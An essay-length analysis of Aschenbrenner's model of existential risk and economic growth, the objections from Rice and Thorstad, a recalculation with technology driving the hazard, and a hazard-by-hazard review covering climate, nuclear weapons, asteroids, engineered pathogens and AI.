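Whether risk rises with the size of the economy depends on the difference between ε and β, and nobody has measured either. Aschenbrenner infers the sign of the difference from history. World output has grown manyfold over the past century, and the danger from technology arguably has too, as nuclear winter, extreme climate change and engineered pandemics became possible. His evidence for the danger includes the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' judgement of how close humanity is to destroying itself. If the share of output spent on safety hasn't fallen over that time, the hazard formula implies that ε is greater than β.

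Aschenbrenner looked for good data on safety spending and found none. He infers that the share spent on safety has risen because almost nobody worked on preventing existential catastrophe a century or two ago, whereas some people do now. He calls this evidence sparse. The inference also assumes the disputed claim that consumption drives risk. If the danger grew because physicists and biologists learned new things, the history of the past century contains no information about ε.

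The same history also fits badly with the values in the simulation. If the economy grows twentyfold while the safety share stays constant, a scale effect of 0.1 would raise the hazard by only 35%, not manyfold. A tenfold rise in the hazard would need a scale effect of about 0.77. Permanent survival would then require β above 0.77 ÷ k, or about 0.38 when k is 2 and 1.5 when k is 0.5. Jones's figure for medicine, the nearest thing to an estimate of β, was 0.29 and probably too high.

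A rising safety share makes the problem worse. With β at 0.3, a thousandfold increase in safety goods should cut the hazard to about an eighth of its previous level. If risk rose tenfold anyway, consumption must be more dangerous than the tenfold rise alone implies. Taken at face value, the argument that ε is above β supports ε being far above β at least as strongly.

Aschenbrenner calls the hopeless regime "surprisingly possible", noting that recent studies of falling returns to research point to a low k. He sets it aside partly because he thinks the moderate case is likelier, and partly because nothing anyone does would matter in a hopeless world. The second point may justify planning for the moderate world, but it doesn't make that world more likely. A forecast of falling risk that relies on this point is conditional on humanity having a chance of survival.

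### The simulated path

To trace the path to the long run, Aschenbrenner solved the model numerically with γ at 1.5, ε at 0.4, β at 0.3, a discount rate of 2% and population growth of 1%. He used a computer search to choose most of the remaining values so that one year on the path would resemble the present. In that year, about 95% of workers are in the consumption sector, consumption per person grows by about 1%, the hazard is about 0.1%, and a year of life is worth about four times annual consumption. He describes the exercise as an illustration of the path's shape, not a formal calibration.

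The hazard starts low and rises with the economy, because almost everybody works in the consumption sector and ε is above β. As people get richer, workers begin to move into safety, and scientists follow later. Consumption growth slows and safety growth speeds up. The growing size of the economy still outweighs this shift for several centuries after the present, so the hazard keeps rising. Then it peaks and begins a slow exponential fall.

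In the model, humanity has about a 19.3% chance of surviving forever. That corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.64, as much as would build up in 1,640 years at today's hazard. If the long-run decline in the hazard had begun today, cumulative risk would be only 0.41, so about three-quarters of it comes from the centuries in which the hazard rises and then slowly begins to fall.

The survival figure also depends on the assumed hazard of 0.1% today. If the whole curve were half as high, the chance of permanent survival would be 44%, and if it were twice as high, less than 4%. The curve's shape is less sensitive to the assumptions, as Aschenbrenner found that the hazard also rose and then fell with other parameter values, as long as ε was above β and γ was above 1.

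Nobody alive today could check the forecast peak in risk against events. Aschenbrenner points out that someone looking at a few hundred years either side of the present would probably see only rising risk, as they would if risk never peaked. He takes this as a reason for caution. The model also assumes a planner who allocates resources according to the preferences of an impatient public, and he warns against reading the resulting path as a prediction of what any particular country will do.

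### Speeding growth up, or stopping it

Aschenbrenner then asks whether faster growth would make catastrophe more likely. In one simulation, the population grows by 2% a year instead of 1% for thirty years around the present. This leaves the population permanently about a third larger than it would have been. He varies population growth because it drives all growth in the model, and he expects similar results from other lasting boosts, such as more research or better education.

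At first the extra growth makes the hazard climb faster, and even hundreds of years later an observer would conclude that growth had increased the danger. But people also become rich enough to care about safety sooner, so the hazard peaks earlier. The chance of permanent survival rises from 19.3% to 20.8%.

Cumulative risk falls by about 0.075, equivalent to 75 years at today's hazard. Jumping the economy thirty years ahead would reduce it by only about 0.03. Part of the difference may be real, because technology takes time to catch up with the larger population and the hazard is lower while it lags. The rest may be numerical error. The method works backwards from the distant future and has to match the fast and slow paths up to the point where they separate. Aschenbrenner describes the match as very good but imperfect, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

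In this model, growth improves the chance of survival only if it makes people permanently richer, and a temporary boom lowers it. If the population grows by 2% a year for forty years and then not at all for the next forty, it ends up the same size as it would have been anyway. The world goes through a period of higher risk with no lasting increase in wealth, and the chance of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points. A temporary slump followed by a full recovery raises it.

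Stopping growth freezes the hazard at the level it has reached. A world frozen at 0.1% a year would be safer for the next few centuries than the growing one, where the hazard keeps rising. But the frozen world's hazard never falls, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

That result assumes that safety research stops along with everything else. If people instead held consumption per person at today's level and put all further growth into safety, the chance of permanent survival would be about 80%. This estimate uses the simulation's values and assumes that safety goods grow at their long-run pace, which would lower the hazard by about 0.44% a year. It is rough, because safety technology would need time to reach that pace, but it is four times the chance on the path the planner picks.

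Growth in safety goods protects people in the model. Extra consumption directly raises the danger and helps only by making people willing to pay more for safety. The argument against stagnation is therefore that an impatient public won't give up enough consumption for safety until it is much richer.

Greater patience would also raise concern for safety. Aschenbrenner calculated how far the discount rate would have to fall, from 2% a year, to have the same effect as doubling everyone's consumption. It would have to fall to 1.87% if γ = 1.1, 1.41% if γ = 1.5, and 1% if γ = 2. These figures are approximations for people who are already fairly well off and face a hazard well below the discount rate. If γ is only slightly above 1, persuading people to care a little more about the future has the same effect as doubling their consumption, which takes seventy years at 1% growth.

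### The 2020 version and the essay

The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford published the revised paper as a working paper in 2020. Its abstract has the same main results as the 2019 draft, including the inverted U and the claim that faster growth improves humanity's chances in the long run. Aschenbrenner began the 2019 abstract by saying that "technological innovation" can create or mitigate the risk of catastrophe. In 2020 he changed that phrase to "human activity", which better fits a formula in which the danger comes from using technology rather than inventing it. He also dropped the abstract's final sentence, a warning that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the scale effect is large and the returns to research diminish quickly.

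In the autumn of the same year he presented the argument to general readers in *Securing posterity*, an essay in the online magazine Works in Progress. He compares humanity to a ship on a stormy ocean that will eventually capsize if it stays put, so it should sail quickly for the shore. The economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended the essay in a post titled *Stagnation is the real risk*.

The examples in Aschenbrenner's essay are mostly cases where using something causes the harm. Besides fossil fuels, he mentions air travel, which is useful but spreads disease, so society can pay to prepare for pandemics. To show that richer people value life more, he compares the long restrictions of 2020 with the milder, shorter ones of 1918, when influenza was arguably deadlier and killed younger people. Wealth may explain part of the difference, but people in 2020 also knew far more about how the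 disease spread, and many could work from home. They were also protecting themselves and their families, as people do when they spend on medicine.

Aschenbrenner concludes from the model that relieving poverty might do more against existential risk than spending on safety directly, because more people would be well off enough to care about the risk. He also argues that raising the alarm about catastrophes might backfire if it led the public to choose slower growth, which would protect people now alive but harm later generations. He thinks American regulators were already too cautious, and blames them for delaying coronavirus tests and treatments.

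Near the end, Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the model leaves things out. Safety is a global public good, so countries may provide too little of it. Risk might also come "directly from the technological development process itself" instead of from the activities that people use technology for.

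## The objection that technology drives the risk, 2019–2023

Issa Rice had raised this possibility about a year before the essay. Aschenbrenner posted his first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2019. Rice replied there in November with a list of questions, several of them about what happens to the hazard when growth stops.

### A thousand years without growth

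If growth halted for 1,000 years, the hazard in Aschenbrenner's model would stay at the level it had reached, and risk would accumulate throughout. Rice instead expected the hazard to drop close to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Rice also imagined a boost that took the economy to the end of growth in an instant. On Rice's reading, the model implies that humanity would almost certainly survive this, since it would spend hardly any time at the dangerous stage. But it seemed to Rice that acquiring all future inventions at once would carry a large risk.

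Rice's intuition matches Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are white, meaning useful or at least harmless, but one may be black, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If one invention in a thousand were black, the chance of surviving 500 draws would be 61%, whether the draws took fifty years or five hundred. Faster growth would then bring the risk sooner without changing its total.

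Rice also compared growth to crossing a street in the rain. In ordinary rain, running keeps a person drier because fewer drops land during a shorter crossing. If the drops hung in the air, the person would hit the same ones at any speed. Falling rain represents the state risk in Aschenbrenner's model, and hanging drops represent the transition risk in the urn.

Alex Holness-Tofts answered in May 2020 that the danger in the model comes from what people do with ideas. Understanding synthetic biology harms nobody, but many laboratories producing exotic organisms might be dangerous. Holness-Tofts acknowledged that this may not hold for every technology. Once somebody knows how to build a sufficiently powerful AI, the damage may be done, whether there is one such system or a hundred.

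Rice and Holness-Tofts also disagreed about how dangerous the world would be if growth stopped. Rice started from Ord's estimate of roughly 19% for man-made risk over the next hundred years, took out misaligned AI and unforeseen technologies, and reduced the share for engineered pandemics, which left between 0.3% and 4%. Holness-Tofts replied that even a risk of 1% a century leads to extinction given enough centuries. Rice accepted that the risk would have to fall further, and added that stopping growth today would be less worrying than stopping it just after the invention of some dangerous technology. On that view, the risk depends on what people already know as well as on what they are currently inventing.

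Philip Trammell, who had supervised Aschenbrenner's work, joined the discussion a few days later. He agreed that the real hazard depends partly on "experiments that might go wrong" at the time, and that the model leaves this out. But he thought Rice was starting from the wrong number, because Ord's figure covers a whole century and most of it comes from technologies Ord expects later in the century. Trammell supposed that the present hazard is 1% a century, and guessed that most of it comes from existing nuclear stockpiles, existing climate instability and the like. If "most" means 80%, a halt to growth would lower the hazard from 1% to 0.8%. When Rice asked where these figures came from, Trammell said he was only putting numbers to his guess.

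At a risk of 0.8% a century, a world that stopped research would last 12,500 years on average, compared with 10,000 years at 1%. If Trammell's guess is anywhere near right, stopping research does little for the long run. But that doesn't show that consumption drives the risk. If everyone consumed less from tomorrow, the warheads left over from past production would still be there, and so would most of the carbon dioxide already in the air. In the 2019 formula, by contrast, the hazard falls as soon as consumption does.

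### Proposed changes to the hazard formula

Holness-Tofts and Ben Snodin, with advice from Trammell, later went through the model's assumptions one at a time. They rejected the common objection that risk should depend on how fast production grows. If the world spent ten times as much on electricity, with a fifth of the new money going to fossil-fuel plants and the rest to capturing the carbon, production would grow very quickly but the climate would be no worse off. They thought speed seems dangerous mainly because people picture production growing faster than safety research.

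They took more seriously the complaint that the formula leaves out the level of technology. They suggested making the hazard depend on the stock of consumption ideas, A, or on the rate at which that stock grows. A version closer to the urn would give each technology some chance of causing a catastrophe on discovery, as in Jones's roulette model. They also proposed using separate values of ε and β for fields such as AI and synthetic biology, and adding malicious actors who research dangerous goods themselves. Safety ideas might arise as by-products of consumption research, or might have to wait until the matching consumption technology existed.

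They doubted that putting A in the formula would be as fruitful as it first looks. They argued that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage, and that a civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons without ever building one. They called this judgement speculative, and wondered whether a nuclear weapon is really a consumption good. The argument works only if everyone who has the knowledge holds back. Where a catastrophe takes very little production, such as a single release of an engineered virus, the number of people who know the method may matter more than how much anyone produces.

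### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad turned these doubts into an argument about the time of perils hypothesis, first in the 2022 working paper and then in the version published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023). The argument is nearly identical in both, though by 2023 he rated Aschenbrenner's model as only one of the best arguments for the hypothesis.

Thorstad addresses the argument to people he calls pessimists, who put existential risk this century at around 20%. He grants that consumption drives climate risk, but pessimists don't get their high estimates from the climate. Ord puts the climate's contribution over the next century at one in a thousand, which is 0.6% of his one-in-six total. Most of the rest comes from misaligned AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad holds that AI risk grows with advances in machine learning, and that the risk of bioterrorism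 grows with the ability to synthesise, analyse and distribute biological materials. If so, slowing technology might reduce the danger more than slowing consumption would. Someone who worried only about the climate could ignore this objection, but would have little reason to think existential risk is high.

An obvious fix is to replace consumption with technology in the hazard formula. Thorstad gives two reasons for doubting that Aschenbrenner's results would still hold. First, technology is an input to production in the model and consumption is an output, so a theorem about consumption may not hold for technology. Second, both sectors use technology, whereas consumption goods do not help produce safety. When the planner moves a worker from consumption to safety, the economy makes fewer consumption goods and more safety goods, and both changes lower the hazard. If technology drives the risk,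 the same move does not reduce the dangerous knowledge.

Thorstad also doubts that safety work is as effective as the model assumes. The proofs rely on society being able to cut risk sharply by moving workers and scientists into safety. With present technology, extra labour may achieve little, and the new technology that would achieve more may itself be dangerous. In his example of an asteroid strike, people can stockpile food, but full protection would require the ability to deflect a large asteroid. Ord and others think that research on deflection would be a bad idea, because the same technology could push an asteroid towards Earth. Thorstad thinks that mining companies and armed forces would be likely to use it, and that their uses are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

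He adds that real governments may not behave like the planner, which is a problem whether consumption or technology drives the risk. In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner responded to the technology objection by building a new hazard formula around it.

### Putting technology into the 2019 formula

Thorstad says there is no good reason to expect the results to carry over. That leaves open whether they do. What follows is a fresh calculation from the equations in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, and neither author should be held responsible for it. Replace C with A, the stock of consumption ideas, and leave the rest alone:

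δ = δ̄ × A^ε × H^(−β)

Safety goods, H, still equal B^α × workers in safety, where B is the stock of safety ideas. Suppose first that the share of people in each job never changes. The number of safety workers then grows at the rate of population growth, n. Writing g_A and g_B for the growth rates of the two stocks of ideas, the hazard grows at

ε × g_A − β × (α × g_B + n)

With fixed shares, both stocks of ideas eventually grow at the same rate. In the earlier example, with k = 1, population growth of 1%, ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, and with α set to 1, that rate is 1% a year. The hazard then falls by 0.2% a year (0.4% − 0.6%), whereas it rises by 0.2% a year under the same assumptions if consumption drives the risk.

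The sign changes because of population growth. In Aschenbrenner's formula, a larger population consumes more, which raises the risk. When technology replaces consumption as the source of risk, extra people raise the risk only if they are scientists working on consumption ideas, and those who work on safety still reduce it.

That may overstate how much population growth improves safety. Monitoring or vaccinating twice as many people takes about twice as many inspectors or doses. In the original forum thread, Trammell had suggested giving population a separate exponent, so that some safety measures could depend on the amount per person. If all safety measures depend on the amount per person, n drops out of the expression and the hazard rises by 0.1% a year. With α at 1, a society that never changes its priorities then becomes safer only if ε is below β, the same condition as in 2019.

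### Knowledge can't be cut back

The main difference between the two drivers appears when the planner can change the shares. The planner can then raise or lower consumption, but can only increase the stock of ideas, A, or hold it constant, because the equation for new ideas never gives a negative number.

If A grows by 1% a year for a century before anyone worries about the risk, it becomes 2.7 times as large, and the hazard is 49% higher than it would otherwise have been. People could reverse an increase caused by consumption by returning to the consumption level of a century earlier, but an increase caused by knowledge is permanent. Offsetting it would permanently take nearly four times as many safety goods.

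Most of the planner's power to reduce risk comes from producing more safety goods, not from cutting consumption. Suppose 5% of workers are in safety and the planner raises this to 50%. Consumption falls by almost half and safety goods increase tenfold. If consumption drives the risk, the hazard falls by 61%. If technology drives it, the hazard falls by 50%, all of it due to the extra safety goods. The gap widens as ε increases, and at ε = 0.9 the hazard falls by 72% in the first case and 50% in the second.

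In the long run the planner can also adjust research. The limit that forces risk down in the 2019 model still applies, but to new ideas instead of extra consumption. When α = 1, another consumption idea does more harm than good once the hazard multiplied by V, the value of survival in years of consumption, reaches 1/ε. The planner then holds back consumption research until safety catches up, and after that the hazard must fall as fast as V rises.

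A planner who can cut consumption never has to exceed the limit, but one who inherits too much dangerous knowledge starts out beyond it and can only wait for the stock of safety goods to grow.

Setting the fall in the hazard equal to the rise in V gives the long-run growth of consumption per person, again with α at 1:

β × (k + 1) × n ÷ (ε + γ − 1)

With γ at 1.5 and the other values as before, this is 0.67% a year, compared with 0.22% when consumption drives the risk. The hazard falls at half that rate. This calculation gives only the long-run rate, not the full path to it. The table compares the two drivers, with β at 0.3 throughout.

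| Annual change in the hazard | Consumption drives risk | Technology drives risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares, ε = 0.4 | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| Fixed shares, ε = 0.9 | +1.2% | +0.3% |
| Planner's choice, ε = 0.4 | −0.11% | −0.33% |
| Planner's choice, ε = 0.9 | no permanent survival | −0.21% |
| Consumption per person frozen, all further growth in safety, ε = 0.4 | −0.2% | −0.6% |
| Consumption per person frozen, all further growth in safety, ε = 0.9 | +0.3% | −0.6% |

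In the bottom two rows, scientists in the right-hand column stop working on consumption ideas altogether.

When technology replaces consumption as the driver of risk, risk still rises and then falls, for the same reason. Survival still requires γ above 1, unless the hazard would fall without any change of priorities. But there is no longer a regime in which humanity is doomed because ε is far above β. In Aschenbrenner's formula, a growing population must consume more in total to avoid becoming poorer, and that extra consumption raises the hazard. When technology drives the risk, more people can use the same ideas without raising the hazard.

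If technology drives the risk, even a very high ε no longer rules out permanent survival. Suppose the economy grew twentyfold over the past century, with four times as many people each producing five times as much, while the share spent on safety stayed constant and the hazard rose tenfold. With β at 0.3, ε would have to be about 2, but in the illustrative case the planner could still reduce the hazard by 0.12% a year. If consumption were responsible, the same history would rule out permanent survival.

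The planner also needs fewer people in safety work when technology drives the risk. In Aschenbrenner's model, almost everyone works in safety in the long run. With technology as the driver, the share settles at about 43% of workers, because making consumption goods with existing ideas no longer adds to the risk.

Thorstad is right that the results don't carry over automatically, but the forecast in this model becomes more optimistic when risk depends on the level of technology instead of consumption. The forecast is much more sensitive to Thorstad's claims about safety work.

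### Whether safety work can keep up

If technology drives the risk, moving workers into safety can't do much by itself. With 5% of workers in safety today, moving all the others there would multiply safety goods by 20 but still leave the hazard at 41% of its present level, and nobody would be making anything to consume. Cutting the hazard to a tenth requires about 2,150 times as many safety goods. The remaining hundredfold increase would have to come from better safety technology and a larger population, which would take around 230 years at 2% growth a year, even with no new consumption ideas. Thorstad's claim that reallocating labour can't produce a manyfold reduction in risk is correct unless safety research keeps succeeding for centuries.

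In the comments on a forum version of his paper, Thorstad wrote that he thought the result depended on two assumptions, that safety research reduces risk exponentially and that it does so quickly enough. He said that Aschenbrenner had supplied a mechanism for the exponential decline but had assumed its speed. He also guessed, without checking, that removing population growth from the model would change little.

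The 2019 equations don't support that guess. Without population growth, the hazard falls only as a power of time, even if consumption and consumption technology stop growing. The power is 1.8 with the values in Aschenbrenner's simulation, but only 0.3 in the illustrative case with k = 1, if doubling the number of scientists doubles the flow of new ideas. With a power of 0.3, catastrophe is eventually certain. Population may well stop growing, and Thorstad's 2023 article cites demographic work projecting that the world's population will shrink.

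The order of discoveries could also keep the planner from reducing the hazard. The table assumes that safety research can run ahead while consumption research slows down. But Holness-Tofts and Snodin suggest that a safety technology may have to wait for the matching consumption technology. Researchers might need a dangerous virus before they could design a vaccine against it, for example. The two stocks of ideas would then have to grow together. With ε at 0.9, the hazard would fall only if both grew by less than about 0.5% a year, and with a constant population it would not fall at all, apart from a one-off gain from moving workers into safety. They also suggest that consumption research produces safety ideas as a by-product, which would help the planner.

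The formula can cover Thorstad's asteroid case if the hazard also rises with the stock of safety ideas, which people can misuse. With β at 0.3 and α at 1, doubling safety ideas doubles safety goods and so lowers the hazard by 19%. If misuse of the same ideas raises the hazard by more than 23%, the research does net harm. The planner should then stop safety research as well as consumption research, which would leave only extra workers to lower the hazard. With a constant population, the hazard would level off above zero, and permanent survival would be impossible.

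Asteroid deflection is an odd example here, because Aschenbrenner's model leaves out natural risks and Ord thinks they are tiny. It shows that a safety technology can be more dangerous than the hazard it addresses, but not how often that happens. Aschenbrenner's examples of safety technology include better locks on nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could turn a lock into a weapon. The forecast requires most safety technology to be like locks rather than deflection, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Ord offers evidence on how much of it is.

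### What depends on the forecast

Thorstad is interested in the curve because of a question in ethics. Many philosophers hold that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, because a vast future is at stake. Thorstad argues that this view is hard to hold for people who think the risk is high.

He begins with a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r) ÷ r, which at a risk of 20% a century equals the value of four centuries. Cutting the present century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds a tenth of a century's value. At a risk of 2%, a cut of a tenth adds the same amount, because it removes less risk but protects a longer expected future.

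Even lasting reductions in risk help less than one might think. Harris (2023) condensed the article in *Summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter, titotal, gave an example. An invention that permanently halved the risk from 20% to 10% per century would raise the value of the future from four centuries to nine, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one.

A time of perils changes the arithmetic. Let the risk be r for N centuries and then drop for good to a lower level. If V_safe is the value of the future once the risk has dropped, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

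f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The first term is the gain within the perilous centuries, which is at most f × v. The second is the increase in the chance of surviving them, multiplied by the value of the future after them. Thorstad's table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk in the perilous period is 20% a century.

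| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

For two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, one sentence in the text gives the value as 160 centuries, but the table and the formula both give 16.

The value of reducing existential risk is large only if the period of danger is short and followed by nearly complete safety. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

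In the bottom row, the later world's risk is 0.01% a century, the same as Ord's estimate of natural risk from asteroids, volcanoes and the like. Man-made risk has therefore almost vanished. An ordinary improvement in safety, such as a risk ten or twenty times lower than today's, would leave the world near the top row.

The existential risk Kuznets curve does not fit neatly into the table, because its hazard falls gradually and the perilous period has no sharp end. The same kind of calculation still works. On the 2019 model's illustrative path with k = 1, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and falls by 0.11% of its value each year, which gives humanity about a 41% chance of never destroying itself. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of reaching any later date by a little under 1%. If natural hazards would otherwise end human life after 10,000 centuries on average, the cut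 is worth around 39 centuries. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century, about 400 times less.

Nearly all the value therefore comes from the forecast that risk will fall, but the value can remain large even if that forecast is probably wrong. For someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the bottom left cell of Thorstad's table is right and a nine-in-ten chance that risk never falls, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth about 16 centuries. Doubts about the driver reduce the value in proportion to their strength, and only near-certainty that risk won't fall would bring it down to a tenth of a century.

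*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, contains a similar argument about constant risk. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at 0.1% a year and 10,000 years at 0.01%. Someone who found the two figures equally credible would expect humanity to last 5,500 years, the same as at a constant risk of 0.018% a year. That is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

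Thorstad calls the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive. In the comments on Harris's summary, a reader, Larks, complained that the article's conclusions read as though Thorstad had refuted the hypothesis. Larks also objected that he leaves out the main reason people believe it, which is that they expect a sufficiently capable AI with the right goals to manage every other danger. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote and says the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in a single paper. That is a reasonable limit, but it means his case against the time of perils covers only arguments that don't rely on AI.

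Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that technology itself could eventually lower the risk. A civilisation may eventually discover nearly everything useful to it, a condition Bostrom calls technological maturity. No new invention could then take it by surprise, and it could build defences against every known threat. The risk would stay at 10% a century only if some threat had no defence, or had one so expensive that nobody would pay for it. Wei Dai put the chance of such a threat at perhaps 20%.

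This argument works best if the danger comes from the rate of technological change, since it then ends when invention stops. If the danger comes instead from the level of technology, it is greatest at technological maturity, and safety depends on whether the defences work. An engineered virus, a nuclear arsenal and a misaligned AI would each need a different defence.

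## What each major hazard depends on

Thorstad's objection depends on the claim that technology drives the gravest risks and consumption drives little besides climate risk. Three imagined changes help to check that claim for each hazard. The first two, a cut in consumption and a halt to research, were used earlier to separate the drivers. In the third, people destroy the dangerous objects, such as warheads or virus collections, but keep the knowledge of how to make them.

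If neither cutting consumption nor halting research lowers a hazard, the hazard comes from existing knowledge or existing objects. Scrapping the objects would show which, since the hazard would fall only if the objects were its source. None of the hazard formulas so far includes a stock of dangerous objects, such as old warheads, which are neither consumption nor knowledge.

The answers in the table are judgements, some much firmer than others.

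| Hazard | Consumption cut | Research halt | Scrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Risk falls | Risk probably rises | Risk falls |
| Nuclear weapons | Little change | Little change | Risk falls until somebody rebuilds |
| Asteroids and their deflection | Little change | Natural risk stays, misuse risk stops growing | Misuse risk falls, natural risk stays |
| Engineered pathogens | Little change | Risk stops rising and may fall somewhat | Risk falls a little |
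| AI | Unclear | Risk probably falls a long way | Risk falls for a few years |

### Climate change

Carbon dioxide emissions follow economic activity, though not one for one. Between 1990 and 2024, world output grew to about 2.6 times its initial level, or roughly 2.8% a year, while fossil fuel emissions grew by about 65%, or roughly 1.5% a year. In 2020, when the pandemic cut world output by about 3%, emissions fell by about 5%. The drop began within weeks because people travelled less, while technology was largely unchanged.

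Climate risk changes more slowly than emissions, but the worst outcomes depend mainly on what people burn from now on. Thorstad treats warming of 10 to 20°C as the range that might lead to extinction, and notes that reaching it might take all the fossil fuel on Earth. Ord thinks even this could fall short of an existential catastrophe. A smaller economy would approach that range more slowly, but this helps only if something cleaner replaces fossil fuels in the meantime.

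Halting research would probably make climate change worse. Emissions per unit of output fell by more than a third between 1990 and 2024, partly because engines, wind turbines and solar panels improved. Without that fall, emissions in 2024 would have been almost 60% higher for the same output. Closing coal plants and scrapping petrol cars would reduce emissions much as a cut in consumption would. As Thorstad grants, the claim that technology drives the risk does not hold for climate change.

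### Nuclear weapons

Consumption doesn't determine the size of nuclear arsenals. The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000, while world output has nearly tripled. The number of warheads per unit of output has therefore fallen by about 94%.

The wealth effect doesn't seem to explain the fall in nuclear warheads either. Richer people may value survival more, but the number of warheads has depended on what governments feared from each other. Most of the fall followed arms treaties and the end of the Cold War, and Russia dismantled thousands of warheads in the 1990s while its economy shrank by around 40%. China has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2020, after decades of rapid growth.

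The number of nuclear warheads is only a rough guide to the danger, since a war fought with a tenth of today's weapons could still be a global disaster, and the chance of war depends on politics. Scrapping warheads would still lower the hazard. If everybody consumed less, governments would probably protect their spending on warheads, which is a small part of their budgets. A research halt would change little, because the basic designs date from the 1940s and 1950s.

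South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, but its engineers still knew how to build them. Such a country is safer as long as its government chooses not to rebuild its bombs. Knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for the nuclear hazard, which supports Holness-Tofts and Snodin's suspicion that ideas do little harm until somebody uses them to build something.

### Asteroid deflection

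Thorstad's asteroid example combines a natural hazard, which changes in consumption or research don't affect, with a man-made one, the misuse of deflection technology. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million.

Asteroid deflection technology is at an early stage. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. If research stopped today, people would have only that much ability to deflect asteroids. Scrapping the technology would be fairly effective against misuse, since a deflection mission takes years to build and is hard to hide, but it would also remove the protection against asteroids.

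The natural risk from asteroids is so small that even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit of a defence against them. A perfect defence would remove a risk of one in a million per century, so it would do net harm if it also brought a one in 500,000 chance that an army or a mining company steered an asteroid into the Earth. Nobody has measured the chance of misuse, but Thorstad's worry is reasonable for asteroids.

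The worry about misuse is weaker for bigger hazards. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30. A defence that removed only a tenth of it would reduce risk by over 3,000 times as much as a perfect defence against asteroids, so it could add over 3,000 times as much misuse risk before doing net harm. Safety research on pandemics would backfire only if the misuse were itself a serious danger.

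### Engineered pathogens

The number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen depends on equipment, skill and published methods. Cutting consumption would hardly reduce the danger, since a single release could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Methods and equipment have become much easier to obtain. A made-to-order gene cost roughly ten dollars per letter of DNA in 2000 and costs under ten cents now, while world output has only about doubled. Better techniques caused nearly all of that drop, and the price would stay low even if consumption fell.

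Cheap synthesis also weakens the case for scrapping collections of dangerous viruses. Destroying a collection restricts access to a virus only while a sample is the easiest way to get it, and that advantage shrinks as building the virus from a published sequence gets easier. A research halt would remove some transition risk by ending experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but published methods would remain, and work on vaccines would stop too.

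The remaining factor is skill, which is harder to copy than a file. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how far AI advice can replace it. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Staff taught safety but no techniques. The core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless kind of virus that doctors use in gene therapy.

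Almost nobody managed all three tasks, with or without AI. The table compares the result with what people expected beforehand.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The people with AI did better on the intermediate steps, getting further than the others at 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. In the cell task, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because success rates were low, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of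 detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

The study used models from mid-2025, and today's are far stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The internet-only group may be more relevant to what drives the risk. With the equipment supplied and access to the open web, about one beginner in fifteen in that group finished within two months. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that much of what they lacked was knowledge people pick up by watching.

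The trial excluded the work of setting up a laboratory and obtaining the materials, which costs money and is easier in a rich country. Pathogen risk therefore depends partly on production. But the production needed is small and getting cheaper, while published knowledge stays in circulation. Of the hazards considered here, engineered pathogens fit Thorstad's claim best.

### Artificial intelligence

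AI fits the claim too, but money matters much more. Developers can make a model more capable by buying more computing power for training or by discovering better methods. The hazard depends on how much a rich economy spends if most progress comes from computing power, and on knowledge if most comes from methods.

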